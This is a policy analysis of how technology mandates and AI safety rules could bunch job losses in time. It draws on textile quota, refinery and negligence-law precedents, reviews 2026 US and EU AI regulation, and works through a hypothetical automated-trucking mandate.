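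Expected requirements can also spur the invention of the technology needed to meet them. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, studied equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from power plant exhaust. They found that existing and expected regulation stimulated invention more than public research spending did. The number of American suppliers rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s, when federal limits tightened. The paper also reports the argument against trading that it strengthens the incentive to innovate at plants with low costs but weakens it equally at plants with high costs. The refinery results fit the claim about high-cost plants.

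Incentives suit a technology that still costs more than the old one, because firms required to buy it too early may cut jobs just to pay for it. A requirement is more useful once the technology is ready and the firms that haven't switched would gain nothing by doing so.

### Textile quotas and the last step

A back-loaded schedule has several steps but leaves most of the change to the last one. The clearest example is a trade agreement signed in 1994, which phased out rich countries' quotas on cloth and clothing from developing countries over ten years. Rich countries had limited these imports since the 1960s, and from 1974 under the Multifibre Arrangement. The 1994 agreement did not require anyone to adopt a technology, but it had published dates, threatened factory jobs and let governments that wanted to protect those jobs choose which products to free from quotas at each step.

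According to the World Trade Organization, the change came in four steps to give importers and exporters time to adjust. *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) lists the steps and how many product codes the United States freed at each.

| Date | Share of 1990 import volume to be freed | American product codes freed |
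|---|---|---|
| January 1995 | 16% | 318 |
| January 1998 | 17% | 744 |
| January 2002 | 18% | 745 |
| January 2005 | 49% | 2,978 |

The schedule left almost half the change to the last day. In practice the share was larger, because the percentages covered all textile products, including those that had never had a quota. The agreement covered 17.1 billion square metres of American imports in 1990, of which quotas limited only 12.2 billion. The other 4.9 billion could make up most of the 5.6 billion required in the first two steps. The first American step included tents and life jackets, which had no quota to remove. *Assuring Development Gains from the International Trading System and Trade Negotiations* (2004), a note by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that importing countries left about 80 percent of their restricted goods to the final step.

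A second provision, which required the remaining quotas to grow faster after each step, should have made their final removal less abrupt. A quota that had been growing by 6 percent a year would have more than doubled over the decade. But China, the most important supplier, did not qualify for the faster growth until it joined the WTO in December 2001. MacDonald explains in *The World Bids Farewell to the Multifiber Arrangement* that the US quota on Chinese cotton trousers had hardly changed since the early 1980s.

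In 2005, China's exports to the United States of the goods freed from quotas in the last step rose by about 270 percent. American imports of Chinese cotton trousers rose by 1,094 percent in the first nine months. *Testing the Theory of Trade Policy* (Harrigan and Barrows, 2009) found that prices of the previously restricted Chinese goods fell by 38 percent that year, while prices of unrestricted goods changed little.

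The change was sudden even though everyone had known for ten years when the quotas would end, partly because the quotas stopped buyers from importing more before then. Long notice should help more with a technology mandate, because firms can buy the new device early.

In March 2004, industry groups from the United States, Turkey and Mexico asked for three more years of quotas. Governments ended the quotas on schedule, but American manufacturers then won new limits on 22 groups of Chinese products until the end of 2008. These limits did not reverse the surge in Chinese imports. The 2006 limit on Chinese cotton trousers was 19.7 million dozen pairs, compared with 2.4 million allowed in 2004.

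In *Workers beneath the Floodgates*, Utar (2018) followed Danish textile workers for a decade after quotas on Chinese goods ended and found long-term losses of earnings and employment. In a VoxEU summary, Utar attributes the lower earnings to workers having to leave manufacturing for service jobs. The study compares them with similar workers whose firms did not make quota-protected products, so it measures the harm from opening the market. How much of that harm came from opening it abruptly is unknown.

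A phased mandate should define each step by what still has to change. A law that requires 20 percent of machines to comply each year should not count machines that already did. If employers in the 20,000-job example could leave 80 percent of the change to the fifth year, about 15,000 people would lose their jobs that year, instead of 3,800.

### What a year of delay costs

Phasing in a rule more slowly reduces the benefit that justified it. The American government postponed its first lead limits for refineries from 1975 to 1979, and research in the 1980s linked lead in the air to lower IQ in children and high blood pressure in adults.

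Let B be the rule's benefit in a full year, minus the cost of complying, and suppose that the benefit grows in step with compliance. The schedule then gives up

B × D,

where D is the sum, over all years, of the share of the industry that has not yet complied. For five equal steps at year ends, D is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2, or three full years of benefit. For n equal steps it is (n + 1)/2.

The next table compares this loss with what workers gain. The last column assumes all the jobs are in the region from the earlier example, where 1,500 people a year can return to work, and gives the maximum total time workers could spend waiting for new work.

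| Schedule | Layoffs | Most in one year | Full years of benefit lost | Years of waiting, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single date, no notice | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 133,000 |
| Single date, three years' notice | 17,148 | 17,148 | 3 | 98,000 |
| Five equal steps | 17,000 | 3,800 | 3 | 60,000 |
| Fifteen equal steps | 12,000 | 1,267 | 8 | 3,600 |

Phasing in a rule in five steps reduces the public benefit by the same amount as giving three years' notice, but workers wait almost 40 percent less with the steps. Steps are therefore the better use of a delay if the rule can be divided.

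With equal steps, each full year of benefit given up allows about 1,000 people to leave by choice who would otherwise have lost their jobs. In an estimate based on Walker's study of air-quality rules, a layoff cost about 1.3 years of pay, or $65,000 for someone earning $50,000. The workers therefore gain about $65 million for each year of benefit lost. If the jobs are scattered across the country and nobody has to queue, a slower schedule is worthwhile only when the rule's net benefit is less than $65 million a year.

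If all the jobs are in one region, the gain is much larger. Replacing an immediate date with five steps saves 73,000 years of waiting, or about 24,000 for each year of benefit lost. At $50,000 per year of waiting, that is worth up to $1.2 billion for each year of benefit lost. Extending the schedule from five steps to fifteen saves at most $570 million for each further year of benefit lost, so the first years of delay are worth the most.

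Requiring the most polluting plants to comply first can also reduce the benefit lost to delay. Suppose that a fifth of the plants produce half of the pollution and that all plants employ the same number of people. If that fifth comply first, a five-step schedule loses 2.25 years of benefit instead of 3, and layoffs stay the same.

### When to pay workers instead

Delaying a rule permanently loses the benefits it would have produced in the meantime. Compensating workers transfers money to them from taxpayers, and the only loss is the cost of raising the taxes. This favours compensation over delay when a rule is valuable and the jobs it removes are scattered.

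Suppose the rule for the 20,000-job industry is worth $500 million a year. Phasing it in over five steps would forgo $1.5 billion of that benefit and save 3,000 people from a layoff, which is worth $195 million to them. Applying the rule at once and paying all 20,000 workers $65,000 each would cost $1.3 billion. The workers would lose nothing on average, and the public would get the whole benefit from the start.

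Lehr and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in principle. If a government could direct aid to exactly the workers a change displaces, it could help them without slowing the change. They doubt that it can, because identifying those workers among everyone who loses a job for ordinary reasons may be costly. A mandate makes this somewhat easier because it applies to a specific product or task, but causes can still be hard to separate, as in the dispute over the Winchester lamp factory. A simple solution is to pay everyone who loses a job at a listed type of plant between the law's passage and a fixed later date, regardless of the cause. Some of the money would go to people who would have lost their jobs anyway.

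Modest payments are not enough when workers can't borrow. Beraja and Zorzi tested a payment of $10,000 to each worker whose occupation firms automate, the maximum under one American programme for people who lose jobs to trade. It raised welfare by less than slowing automation did, because it did little for workers' finances later in the transition. Combining the two measures produced large gains.

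Money also does not shorten a queue for training places and jobs. When an employer in Levy Yeyati's model cuts a job five years after the peak instead of at the peak, almost two-thirds of the benefit goes to other people in the queue. An employer who had to compensate the displaced worker in full would still ignore most of the harm from cutting the job early. Where a rule hits one town or one occupation, the choice is between a slower schedule and more capacity to retrain and hire people.

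Few schedules are long enough to let most workers move to other work. Lehr and Restrepo estimated that workers in the United States left disrupted jobs at a rate of 2.7 percent a year when automation replaced routine tasks, and 1.8 percent a year under competition from Chinese imports. They inferred these rates by fitting a model to lost earnings, which is less certain than counting people who change jobs. In Colombia, where the government cut tariffs by 37.5 percent in two years, the rate was about 3 percent. Lehr and Restrepo calculated that tariffs there should still have been at a quarter of their original level ten years after the reform began, and that such fast cuts would have been justified only if workers had left at a rate of 20 percent a year. At 3 percent a year, just over a third of the affected workers would have moved after fifteen years, so even a slow rule would need to be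 paired with aid for the rest.

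## Judging whether an AI safety rule would synchronize job losses

A rule that requires companies to test, audit or supervise AI does not require anyone to use it. The deadlines for logging devices and digital television forced people to switch technology, but most AI safety rules place duties on the companies that develop AI, so an employer can keep its human staff without breaking them. Such a rule can still affect jobs indirectly by changing when AI systems reach the market, what they cost, and who is liable when something goes wrong.

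Synchronized displacement happens when many employers cut the same kind of job at about the same time. A safety rule could cause it only by giving many employers a new reason to replace staff around the same date. Few of the rules governments had adopted or proposed by December 2026 would do that.

### What the current rules do to adoption

The table sorts the main rules by their likely effect on employers. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

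| Rule | Legal form | Who must act | Effect on employers' use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking, United States | Regulation issued in 2024 | Carmakers | Requires an automated system, but the driver stays |
| China's "AI Plus" plan | Policy targets for 2027 and 2030 | Government bodies | Encourages it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Law adopted in 2024 | Developers and the organisations that use AI | Raises its cost and sets a common date |
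| California, New York and Illinois laws | State laws | Frontier developers | Hardly any |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments | Six technology companies | Hardly any |
| Federal framework for new models | Voluntary in form, text unpublished | Frontier developers | Can delay it |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Frontier developers | Can delay it |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Frontier developers | Delays it until approval |
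| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Frontier developers | Can delay it and limit the pace of development |

The braking rule is the only one that legally requires an automated system. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit nearly all new cars and light trucks with systems that brake automatically when a crash is imminent. The rule removes no driving jobs, and it could speed up adoption only a little because twenty carmakers had promised in 2016 to make a less capable version standard by September 2022.

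China's plan comes closest to a general push to adopt AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025 and aims for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. On a logistic curve, going from 70 to 90 percent in three years requires a κ of 0.45. The full transition from 10 to 90 percent would take about 10 years, compared with 17 for the median digital technology. But the plan puts no legal duty on individual employers, and a phone with a built-in assistant may count towards the target as readily as a program that does a clerk's work. China could therefore meet both targets without losing many jobs. The bigger risk to jobs is that local officials and state-owned companies compete to show results in the same few years.

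The EU AI Act puts duties on employers and other organisations that use high-risk AI systems, as well as on the systems' developers. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing borrowers. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest.

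American rules focus on developers. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in carrying out its law, SB 53, will matter well beyond the state. Congress has moved more slowly. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

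*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

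None of the three requires employers to use AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier House draft that had one title for frontier AI and a separate one for the workforce. That division makes sense for rules that apply only to developers, but the people who set dates for the safety title then have no particular reason to ask when those dates will affect workers.

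The White House accord has the nearest deadline. Hashim and colleagues report that frontier developers have until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. According to Reuters, the six companies that agreed to this are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The shared deadline creates jobs for auditors.

### Safety rules that only a machine can satisfy

A rule could synchronize job losses by requiring an automated system to do work that people now do, or by setting a standard for speed or completeness that no human team can meet. The closest precedent is the logging-device rule, which the agency forecast would remove clerical work equal to about 7,200 full-time jobs. Automated driving is the largest possible case, because the system would replace the driver whose safety it improves.

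Even when a rule leaves companies no alternative to software, its effect on checking jobs is hard to predict. Suppose a payments company employs 100 people to check 20,000 of its million daily transactions, a 2 percent sample. A new rule requires the company to check all of them. Doing that by hand would take 5,000 people, so the company buys software and its staff examine whatever the software flags. Assuming a flagged transaction takes as long to examine as a sampled one, the company needs 50 people if the software flags 1 percent of transactions and 150 if it flags 3 percent. Jobs disappear only when the software flags a smaller share than people used to sample.

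The regulator affects the share of transactions flagged for human review when it decides how many bad transactions the software may miss. A strict limit makes companies flag more transactions and employ more people to review them. If the software later became more accurate, every company using it would flag fewer transactions, which could cut jobs across the industry long after the rule took effect.

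The American proposals do not contain a requirement of this kind. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require developers to be able to shut their systems down, which would not replace any workers. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported the idea. Monitoring AI systems may require AI, but most of that work is new. For now, the case that an AI safety rule would displace workers in this way rests on argument and on evidence from older devices.

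### Approval that holds systems back

Approval rules could synchronize adoption by making employers wait. Firms that would have adopted a system at different times would all get access to it on the day the government approved it. The closest precedent is the surge in American imports of Chinese clothing when textile quotas ended in 2005.

Whether job losses bunch together depends on what employers do while they wait for the system's release. If they start evaluating it only after release, adoption happens later but at the same pace, and peak displacement stays the same. If they prepare during the wait, the adoption that would have taken place in that time can happen almost at once.

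In the 20,000-job example with a κ of 1, a hold lasting T years around the midpoint of the curve delays

20,000 × tanh(T/4)

job losses. A one-year hold would put 4,900 losses on the release date, as many as the worst year would have brought without it. A two-year hold would put 9,200 there. These are upper limits, since few employers could be ready to cut staff on the first day.

The United States carried out an unplanned test in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and both returned on 1 July (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as revoking public access to the model.

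OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and a related account, both from the Center for American Progress. So leading models from two rival companies became widely available within about a week of each other, after the government had held both back.

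The holds were too short to bunch many job losses. Even at the fastest point of the κ = 1 curve, employers would cut only about 260 of the 20,000 jobs in 19 days. Older models also stayed on the market, so an employer who wanted to automate a task could often start with one of those.

The episode had no measured effect on employers, and the usual statistics could not have shown one. The official American payroll survey counts jobs in the pay period that includes the 12th of each month, so almost the entire withdrawal fell between the June and July counts. A better test would use companies' usage records to compare hiring and dismissals over the following months at firms that relied on the withdrawn models and firms that used a competitor's.

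The withdrawal may have given employers a reason to replace staff more slowly. A firm that dismissed staff on 11 June because Fable 5 could do their work would have lost the model the next day. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes federal policy at the time as case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary licensing imposed after release. Employers who cannot predict whether a model will remain available have reason to keep people who can do the work without it.

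The same uncertainty makes it harder for employers to prepare for a release date, since none has been announced. The administration reportedly finished its framework for new models in early August but did not publish it, and Conner notes that it is unclear which models the framework covers.

A permanent approval system would be more predictable, so employers would be more likely to prepare. Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would approve models individually, which would normally spread releases out. Releases would likely bunch together if the regulator approved models in batches, or if a temporary halt covered every advanced model and ended on one day. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI proposal are narrower than such a halt. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes them as targeted authority to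 stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

### One compliance date for many employers

A common compliance date can also make many firms redesign their work at once, even if the rule requires no automation. To comply, a company may have to document each step of a process, clean up its records and retrain its staff. Automating the process requires much of the same preparation, so a firm that must pay for that preparation anyway may decide to automate at the same time.

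Suppose automating an office task costs $300,000 and saves $80,000 a year. The firm accepts only projects that pay for themselves within three years, and this one takes 3.75, so it waits. Now a rule applies to every firm, whether or not it uses AI, and makes the firm spend $100,000 on preparation that automation would also need. The extra cost of automating falls to $200,000, which the savings cover in 2.5 years. In general the firm goes ahead if

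(F − C)/s ≤ P,

where F is the cost of automating, C the part of it that the rule makes the firm pay anyway, s the yearly saving and P the longest acceptable payback period. If many firms face the same date and similar costs, many will reach this decision together.

If only AI users have to pay the $100,000, the rule discourages automation. A firm that keeps its human staff avoids the cost, so automating would cost $400,000 and take five years to pay back. The EU AI Act mostly works this way because its duties apply to high-risk AI systems. A rule on the quality of decisions, whether made by people or machines, would work as in the first case.

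Companies could still rush to adopt AI systems before the EU deadlines. As adopted, the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the main deadline, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities, however, must make theirs comply by a later date. A company close to adopting a system therefore has a reason to do so before the main deadline, as trucking companies did when the logging rule let them keep older recorders.

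The proposed postponement weakens the incentive to hurry, and firms that have seen one date postponed may expect more postponements. Firms that do rush may also avoid improving their systems later, since a significant change would end the exemption. Comparing when companies bought high-risk systems with when they bought similar systems that the Act does not cover would show whether the date mattered.

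Most of the SAFE AI Act, a draft US law, would take effect 18 months after it became law. Hashim and colleagues call this wait the draft's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. Shortening it would probably add little to the risk of synchronized job losses, because the shared deadline applies to developers and requires no employer to change anything.

The evidence that shared compliance dates lead firms to make decisions around the same time comes from other industries, such as trucking and refrigerants. AI compliance dates could plausibly have the same effect, but no one has measured it.

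### Costs that small firms cannot carry

Compliance costs can displace workers by closing firms. Much of the cost of an audit is the same for companies of any size, so it burdens small ones most. If they close, larger competitors that use more automation may serve their customers with fewer staff. For example, if a 40-person firm closed and a rival hired 25 people to do its work, the net loss would be 15 jobs, but 40 people would have to look for new ones.

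Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that early regulation of new technology tends to entrench established companies, partly because they help write the rules. One example is a Mississippi law that requires social networks to verify users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor to the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another, said it lacked the means to comply. The case is good evidence that compliance costs can push small services out of a market, but weak evidence about jobs, because Bluesky left one state and did not close. The article is also a general argument for legal restraint, so its examples are of regulation that went wrong.

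Drafters have tried to limit this problem with size thresholds. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Great American AI Act draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, while the state laws use a revenue test only to define a "large frontier developer". Compliance costs of $2 million a year would take 4 percent of revenue from a company just above the federal threshold but 0.2 percent from one with $1 billion. Companies just below the threshold would have a reason not to grow, as small refineries did under the American lead limits.

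The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act also varied its duties by developer size. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) shows that all frontier developers would have had to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, while the section on licensed outside verifiers was aimed at very large developers. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, which could close a small company within weeks.

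However, if a small AI developer closed, few people would lose their jobs directly, because such companies have few employees. Its customers would probably switch to another supplier, and their employees' jobs would depend on what that supplier's product could do. For closures to synchronize job losses, a rule would have to impose expensive duties on small employers in an ordinary industry. The EU AI Act could impose some duties of this kind, but an employer can avoid them by not using a high-risk system.

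A shortage of auditors is a more immediate concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, said of the July FRONTIER bill that a market for private verification would take years to set up. If dozens of companies needed audits by the same date and there were only a few qualified auditors, the price of an audit would rise, as the price of hiring television tower crews probably did. Large companies could pay it, but smaller ones might have to delay a product, which would slow their customers' adoption of AI.

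### When human work looks negligent

A court could in effect require a technology that no legislature has mandated. Under negligence law, anyone who fails to take reasonable care must pay for the resulting harm. If AI makes fewer dangerous mistakes than people at some task, an injured customer may argue that leaving the task to people was careless.

*The T. J. Hooper* is a well-known American precedent. In 1928, two tugs without reliable radios lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Weather forecasts received by radio would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of these two liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

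In 1947 Hand expressed the general test as an inequality. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. When a precaution only reduces the probability, P is the reduction. Suppose a firm's human checkers let through one error in a typical year, costing $400,000, and AI would halve the risk. The expected saving is $200,000 a year. If the system costs $100,000 a year, the test favours using it.

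Current proposals would weaken that case by making AI more expensive. The SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. If developers raised the system's annual price by $150,000 to cover expected liability, it would cost $250,000 and the test would no longer favour it. This rule alone would tend to slow adoption, unless it made AI so much safer that the savings grew as well.

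The tug owners had to add radios but could keep their crews. Negligence law might similarly require AI as a second check on a doctor or an inspector without making it careless to employ that person. Jobs would be at risk only once the person added nothing to the system's safety or reduced it, and even then the employer might be able to move the person to other work.

Judgments also arrive one at a time, often years after an accident, and usually bind courts in only one place. Dickinson recommends this gradual lawmaking over statutes written for a particular technology, and it would normally spread adoption out. Liability insurance is the exception, because an insurer can write the same condition into thousands of policies that renew within a year. If several large insurers charged employers much more for cover when they didn't use AI, those employers could face something close to a deadline.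 This is plausible, but the tug case shows only that courts can require a technology, not that they have ever synchronized layoffs.

### Rules that spread job losses out

Requirements for human oversight keep some work for people. Under the EU AI Act, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system, override its output and stop it, and organisations that use one must give this task to people with the necessary training and authority. If oversight takes a share θ (theta) of the labour that the old process needed, the number of jobs that automation removes falls from N to

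N(1 − θ).

If θ is 25 percent, the 20,000-job industry loses 15,000 jobs and keeps 5,000 for overseers. If κ is 1, peak displacement falls from 5,000 to 3,750 jobs a year.

If a government dropped the oversight requirement on a single date, after AI had become reliable enough, employers could remove up to 5,000 overseers at once. Reducing the requirement in phases, perhaps from checking every decision to checking a sample, would avoid that. The θ of 25 percent is invented, and a weak oversight rule might preserve almost no jobs, since one person can approve hundreds of automated decisions a day without reviewing any of them closely.

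The SAFE AI draft contains a different kind of oversight rule, which would let the government require AI developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to accept limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Few people do that research, but slower progress would delay automation in every other occupation. It would also delay the gains from automation, and if the government lifted a limit all at once, it would recreate the problem of a single release date.

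State AI laws with different dates would also spread out compliance, as Britain's regional dates did for the television switchover. The sponsors of the SAFE AI proposal want its rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, according to Representative Sara Jacobs's office. Representative Celeste Maloy, the proposal's Republican sponsor, said it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

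Many companies would prefer one set of rules. Representative Scott Peters welcomed the July version of the FRONTIER Act because it would replace a "fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte. That version would have overridden some state laws, but the revised version and the other two proposals leave stronger state laws in place. Differing state laws stagger compliance less than the number of states suggests, because a company that sells the same system everywhere may follow the strictest state's rules nationwide from the day they apply.

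Like oversight, certification delays adoption because it makes AI more expensive and takes time. A hospital or bank that has to wait for a certified product will adopt AI later than a company that can use any product. If the certifier reviews applications in order, certified products come out gradually. Employers adopt at the same time only if the certifier issues all its decisions at once or if they wait for a single dominant product.

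### How much adoption is left to speed up

A mandate can bring forward only adoption that has not yet happened. Levy Yeyati reports that generative AI has spread through workplaces faster than personal computers did. In the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, the share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 9.7 percent in early August 2025.

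Those two figures allow a rough fit of the log-odds formula. The log-odds rose from −3.26 to −2.23 in about 1.9 years, so κ was about 0.54 and the transition would take about 8 years. If only half of all firms would ever use AI this way, κ is 0.58. Both estimates are more than twice the 0.26 median for digital technologies. The models available in 2026 can do much more than those of 2025, so adoption may have sped up since.

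If a rule raised κ to 1, peak displacement in the 20,000-job industry would rise 85 percent, from about 2,700 jobs a year to 5,000. For a technology with κ = 0.16, the typical speed for technologies that firms adopt, the same rule would raise the peak more than sixfold, from 800 jobs a year to 5,000. The rule would shorten the transition by less than 4 years in the first case and by 23 years in the second.

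The employment data are harder to interpret. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records and found a 13 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Levy Yeyati also cites French evidence that firms adopting AI increased employment on average, though results depended on how they used it.

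These findings are compatible, because an average across all workers can hide a loss among new entrants, and a firm that gains customers through AI may grow while its competitors shrink. All the findings predate the most capable current models. The American result also covers a period of rising interest rates and a slump in technology hiring, although the comparison within firms removes some of that influence. If AI did cause the fall, many employers cut back on the same kinds of young workers at about the same time without any legal deadline, probably largely by hiring less. That spares existing staff but leaves school leavers and graduates with fewer openings.

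The share of firms using AI also overstates how much AI has changed jobs. A firm counts as a user if it writes advertisements with a chatbot, even if every employee still does the same job. Redesigning the work may take much longer, as it did at AT&T, and a mandate could still speed up that process. To measure it, researchers would have to ask employers each quarter how many jobs of a particular kind they had replaced with AI, starting before the employers expected a rule.

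## Drafting a phase-in for one AI rule: automated trucks

Suppose the United States passes a law in 2028 to reduce truck crashes. From 1 January 2035, the law requires any truck hauling a load 150 miles or more to use certified automated driving on approved motorway routes. "Certified" means the system can drive the route with nobody aboard. No such rule exists, and the dates are invented.

Carriers would dismiss drivers to save on wages and keep trucks running without rest breaks, though the law would not require the dismissals. Federal rules let a driver drive for up to 11 hours and then require 10 hours off duty, so a driverless truck could do the work of about two drivers.

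### Driverless trucks in 2026

A few companies already run automated trucks. By June 2026, Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles, and the freight carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 (Paxton, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, 2026). Aurora introduced a second generation of driverless trucks in July, and its manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026 (FleetOwner, *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*, 2026).

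Its rival Kodiak is at an earlier stage in long-haul freight. In late September its chief executive, Don Burnette, expected to put the first truck without a supervising driver on the road at the end of the year (Hays (2026), *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*). The carrier DTL Transport has since ordered driverless trucks from Kodiak (Guthrie (2026), *Kodiak announces historic order for driverless trucks*). Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas.

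State rules determine where companies may test automated trucks. California began issuing permits for heavy automated trucks in August 2026, and Aurora and Kodiak were among the first to get them (Lockridge 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). Days earlier, the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, had sued to have the state's rules repealed (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The permits allow testing but do not require any carrier to automate.

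### Why someone might propose it

In 2024, 798 drivers of heavy trucks died on the job in the United States (Fox 13 News' *Deadliest jobs in America revealed*). Removing the driver would prevent such deaths on approved routes even if the trucks crashed as often as before. But most people who die in crashes with large trucks are outside the truck, and they would be safer only if automated trucks crashed less often.

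There is little evidence on that. Driverless taxis have a much longer record than driverless trucks, but mostly on city streets. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds, about twenty times as much as a car, and at 65 miles an hour it has roughly 135 times the kinetic energy of a car at 25. It has to detect a stopped vehicle from much farther away, and it often has no safe place to pull over when something fails. A good record in taxis is a reason to test driverless trucks, but the trucks still need their own tests.

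The trucks' own mileage is far too small to show whether they are safer. Suppose that trucks with human drivers have two fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. In 440,000 miles they would have about 0.009, so a clean record over that distance means almost nothing. If the true rate is λ per mile, the chance of no fatal crash in n miles is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so showing with 95 percent confidence that automated trucks are no worse takes

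n = 3/λ, or 150 million miles without a fatal crash.

One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 240 million miles. Motorways are safer than the average road, so a fair comparison with human drivers on the same routes would need even more miles.

This is a strong objection to passing the law today, and safety advocates would be right to raise it. But 1,000 trucks each driving 150,000 miles a year would cover 150 million miles in one year, so the law could require that record before the first step. It should not accept a company's own progress report instead. Kodiak describes its long-haul safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe enough, as 93 percent complete (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026)). That figure measures progress on the argument, not the probability that the truck is safe.

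### How many drivers the rule would reach

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* lists 2,235,100 jobs in 2024, including the self-employed. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), which excludes the self-employed, lists 2,062,040 jobs in May 2025, with average pay of $59,710. The rule would not cover most of these drivers because they drive locally or work for companies whose main business is not trucking.

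A better starting point is the estimate in the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024) that about 425,000 drivers work for long-distance truckload carriers, which fill a whole trailer for one customer. This is the low case. The high case, about 740,000, also counts about 157,000 drivers at carriers that combine small shipments and 156,000 self-employed drivers. Some of these additional drivers work only locally, but neither total includes long-distance drivers in the private fleets of shops and manufacturers.

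Multiplying the number of drivers by two more shares gives the number of exposed jobs. The first is the share of long-distance freight that travels on approved routes, assumed to be 40 percent in the low case and 90 percent in the high case. The second is the share of the work on those trips that the system removes. Both cases assume 80 percent, because people would still have to move trailers between the motorway and the warehouse. The low case gives 425,000 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 136,000 jobs, and the high case gives 740,000 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 533,000.

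Trucking employment is already falling for other reasons. FreightWaves' *Truck transportation jobs running at an 8-year low* reports 1,464,100 jobs in the industry in March, the fewest since the end of 2017. That count includes office staff and mechanics but omits independent owner-operators. If analysts used 2026 as the baseline without adjusting for the weak freight market, they could blame the rule for unrelated job losses or miss losses hidden by a recovery.

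### Changing employers does not count as attrition

High driver turnover doesn't show that carriers could automate without layoffs, because most drivers who leave go to another carrier. The industry's average turnover rate was 44.2 percent in 2025, down from 48 percent in 2024, according to American Transportation Research Institute figures reported by Heavy Duty Trucking. Transport Topics' *Trucking Turnover Risk Rises With Freight Rebound* reports that a record 58.1 percent of drivers in a spring 2026 survey were looking for a new truck-driving job.

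The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 237,600 openings a year for truck drivers between 2024 and 2034, and growth accounts for only about 8,900 of them. The other 228,700 or so come from drivers leaving the occupation, about 10 percent of all drivers each year. The Bureau excludes job changes within an occupation, so a driver who moves from one carrier to another does not count.

Suppose a carrier has 100 drivers and 44 leave in a year, about 10 to quit truck driving and 34 to join other carriers. If this carrier alone automates, it can cut 44 jobs without dismissing anyone, because its rivals are hiring. If a legal deadline leads every carrier to cut 44 percent of its drivers in the same year, the 34 who would have switched carriers can't find openings, so each carrier has to lay off about that many.

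Even 10 percent may be too high, because fewer drivers move to other occupations when employers there aren't hiring. Similarly, turnover between carriers fell in 2025 because a soft freight market left fewer open positions.

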